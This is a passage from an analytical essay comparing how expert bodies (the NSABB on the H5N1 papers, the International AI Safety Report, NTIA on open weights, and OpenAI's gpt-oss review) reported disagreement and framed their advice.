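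In December 2011, the board had advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous. The board wanted the government to share the withheld details only with scientists who needed them, an arrangement similar to VETTED. But experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly.

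The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, and heard unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that all 18 voting members now supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's, they voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific revisions. Twelve is exactly two-thirds of 18, so a rule requiring more than two-thirds would have left the board without a recommendation on Fouchier's paper.

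The board printed both sides' reasons:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | No. The altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The viruses seemed to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain. |
| Would it help public health? | It might improve the monitoring of outbreaks and preparations for a pandemic. | Probably not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and monitoring was too weak to catch a new strain in time. |
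| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the results could damage it. | It was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to be fully realised soon. |

The members disagreed about what the experiments showed, which is a factual question. The board's stated standard was to support publication unless the information could be directly misused to create a significant and near-term risk, or unless the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. The minority's reasons fit the same standard, so the two sides apparently disagreed more about the evidence than about how much risk to accept.

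But the board reported votes only on its recommendations, not on the reasons for them, so readers can't tell whether all 12 members of the majority thought the data were safe or whether some thought them risky but worth publishing. The two groups would need different evidence to change their minds.

The board said it would have to consider publication again if the paper included additional details that would let someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread between mammals through the air. It advised leaving such details out. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggested that the board had a specific result in mind, because Fouchier had told the meeting about a finding that was not in the paper.

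### Complaints about the March meeting

Two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a letter in which Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused National Institutes of Health (NIH) officials of arranging the meeting to get the result they wanted. The NIH had funded both studies. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his complaints. He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the board's advice, and that nobody from the front line of bird flu control spoke. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard, because it ignored careless or rogue scientists. However, he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

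*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge point by point. She said that NIH had sent members a draft agenda a week before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented the people who monitor and control the virus, and that many members had described the briefing as "thorough and helpful".

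Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the meeting was closed and the briefing was classified. CIDRAP News reported both letters in detail, but Osterholm's own research centre publishes it. Whatever anyone's motives, there was a conflict of interest, because an agency that had funded the research organised the meeting to decide what to advise about publishing it.

Ehrlich also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper and, two years later, proposed in *H5N1* (2014) replacing the board with an independent presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and set its own agenda. Under this proposal, an agency that had funded a study could take only a limited part in discussing it. Ehrlich also thought secrecy had damaged the board, because leaks circulated, some of them inaccurate, and members could not correct them without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

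The government followed the majority. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) reported the 12 to 6 vote and announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the recommendation. He gave the majority's reasons but none of the minority's, and did not mention the board's warning about additional details.

The dissenters lost the vote, but later policy addressed some of their concerns. From 2013, the health department reviewed proposals for similar H5N1 research at a level above the funding agency, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. It also required that the virus could have evolved naturally, a condition related to the minority's doubts about laboratory mutations. Epstein considers this the most important criterion and criticises a 2024 policy for dropping it.

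### A scientific report without recommendations

The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 people wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The writers took comments from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and from senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. The reviewers did not vote. The writers had full discretion over the text and accepted the suggestions they thought appropriate. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government.

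Bengio and colleagues say that contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings but give no numbers for the agreement or the disagreement. On jobs, for instance, they write that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. A reader can't tell whether economists are evenly divided or one side is only a few people. For progress up to 2030, they present four scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration, without choosing between them.

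The International AI Safety Report separates questions of fact from policy choices by giving each topic one section on gaps in the evidence and another on challenges for policymakers. For open-weight models, the main gap is whether safeguards against tampering work in the real world. The challenges include how to gain the benefits of open models without much more risk, and who should be accountable when someone modifies a model to do harm.

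The separation isn't complete. The writers state that they make no specific policy recommendations, but also say that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". That is advice, though few experts would object to it. The writers leave governments to decide the harder question of whether some open-weight models should face special requirements or receive special exemptions.

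The report's evidence stops at the end of November 2025, before the sharp rise in AI's cyber abilities in 2026. Its account of the arguments will stay useful longer than its measurements, such as the estimate that open models were less than a year behind closed ones.

Two ministers drew different lessons from the same document in their forewords to it. Britain's AI minister stressed security and the work of the UK AI Security Institute. India's technology minister called for responsible openness and fair access to computing power and data.

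### Advice that depends on later evidence

President Biden asked in an executive order for a report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It then published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

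In a fact sheet released with its report on 30 July, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of currently available systems. It said the government should collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option of restricting some kinds of model later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's reasons. NTIA thought it was difficult to predict what future models would do, and that even with perfect predictions it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits.

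Conditional advice suits a field that changes this fast, but it needs to specify what would trigger a change in policy. NTIA advised the government to prepare policy responses to different risk scenarios, which left the triggers still to be written. A developer can't tell from "restrict publication if the risks grow" whether its own model would be restricted. A more useful condition would be that the government will reconsider its policy if, for example, an open model completes a specified share of the tasks on a particular cyberattack test.

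President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, has still done some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted by testing several leading open models. But officials had no agreed test for whether a particular release justified a change of policy, so they had to argue about it after the weights were out.

OpenAI sought narrower advice before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, asking outsiders to check the method it had used to train and test the model for malicious tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names three reviewers: METR, which tests AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question the people who did the work.

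The reviewers made 22 recommendations:

| Urgency, according to reviewers | Made | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Lower | 10 | 2 | 8 |

OpenAI ran new analyses, tested the model with stronger supporting software, and explained more clearly its assumptions about attackers with few resources. It also summarised the recommendations it had adopted and the three urgent ones it had not. Outsiders can therefore check how the company responded to criticism, which they cannot do from the Bellagio text or Collins's statement. OpenAI adopted nine of the 12 urgent recommendations, but the content of the other three matters more than the count, since one serious flaw in a test can outweigh nine improvements in how it is reported.

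The reviewers checked how OpenAI measured the danger, but OpenAI decided how much danger was acceptable, so the reviewers' names on the model card do not mean that they supported publication. The numbers also do not show whether the three reviewers agreed with one another.

### What a reader learns from each document

| Document | How many held each view? | Which disputes are factual? | What would change the advice? | Who made the value judgment? |
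|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bateman and colleagues | All 18 signed every point; no numbers on open questions | Partly clear from the open questions | Better evidence on marginal risk, with no threshold | Left to whoever decides on a release |
| NSABB, March 2012 | 12 and 6, on the recommendation only | Clear from the two sets of reasons | Additional details of a specified kind | The board, then the health secretary |
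| Bengio and colleagues | Not given | Mostly clear from the evidence gaps | No single recommendation to change | Left to governments |
| NTIA | One agency's view after 332 comments | Mainly forecasts about future models | Evidence of greater risk, with triggers to follow | NTIA for current models, the government for later ones |
| OpenAI | Not given for the reviewers | The review covered only test methods | Reviewers' criticisms changed the tests | OpenAI |

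Only the biosecurity board could report how many members held each view, because only the board had asked its members a yes-or-no question about a particular publication. The Bellagio signatories and Bengio's team addressed a much wider range of issues, but they had no single decision on which to count opinions. A developer that wants to count its panel's views has to ask about a specific model and specific forms of access, so the answers will be of little use for judging the next model.

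### Does visible dissent let officials choose?

If experts publish their disagreements, an official can justify either releasing or withholding a model by quoting the experts who agree with that choice, so the advice doesn't constrain the decision. A single agreed recommendation is harder to evade because an official who ignores it has to do so openly.

The example panel's majority cycle makes this problem worse, because an official could truthfully cite a majority for any of the three options.

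However, officials and companies can also quote selectively from agreed or neutral text. In their scientific report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous", and that this depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Tse and colleagues left out both qualifications when they cited this passage in their framework for the most advanced open models. They later require wide safety margins, but someone who read only the citation would think Bengio and colleagues favoured open release more than they did.

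Hiding dissent also leaves officials free to influence the advice in advance by choosing the members, speakers and agenda. If the biosecurity board had published only its majority's conclusion, outsiders would have had much less reason to ask how NIH had run the meeting. Unanimity does not make advice last longer either. The board's unanimous recommendation of December 2011 lasted about three months.

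Publishing how many members held each view makes selective quotation harder. An official who sides with six members against 12 has to explain why, whereas one who is told only that "some experts believe" something can use that to support almost any decision. The board had published its report a few days before Collins's statement, so anyone could check what the statement left out. The objection is stronger against reports that describe a range of views without counting them.

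It also matters whether experts disagree about facts or values. When they agree on the facts but weigh monopoly against misuse differently, an elected government is entitled to choose between their views, and hiding the disagreement would take that choice away. The government is not entitled to pick whichever estimate of a cyberattack's likelihood suits its policy. A panel that states which kind of disagreement it has makes it easier to criticise an official who treats a disputed fact as a matter of preference.

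Reporting numbers does not resolve a majority cycle, but a panel can at least print the three comparisons together. A reader who learns that 60 experts prefer OPEN to VETTED can then also see that 75 prefer HOSTED to OPEN.
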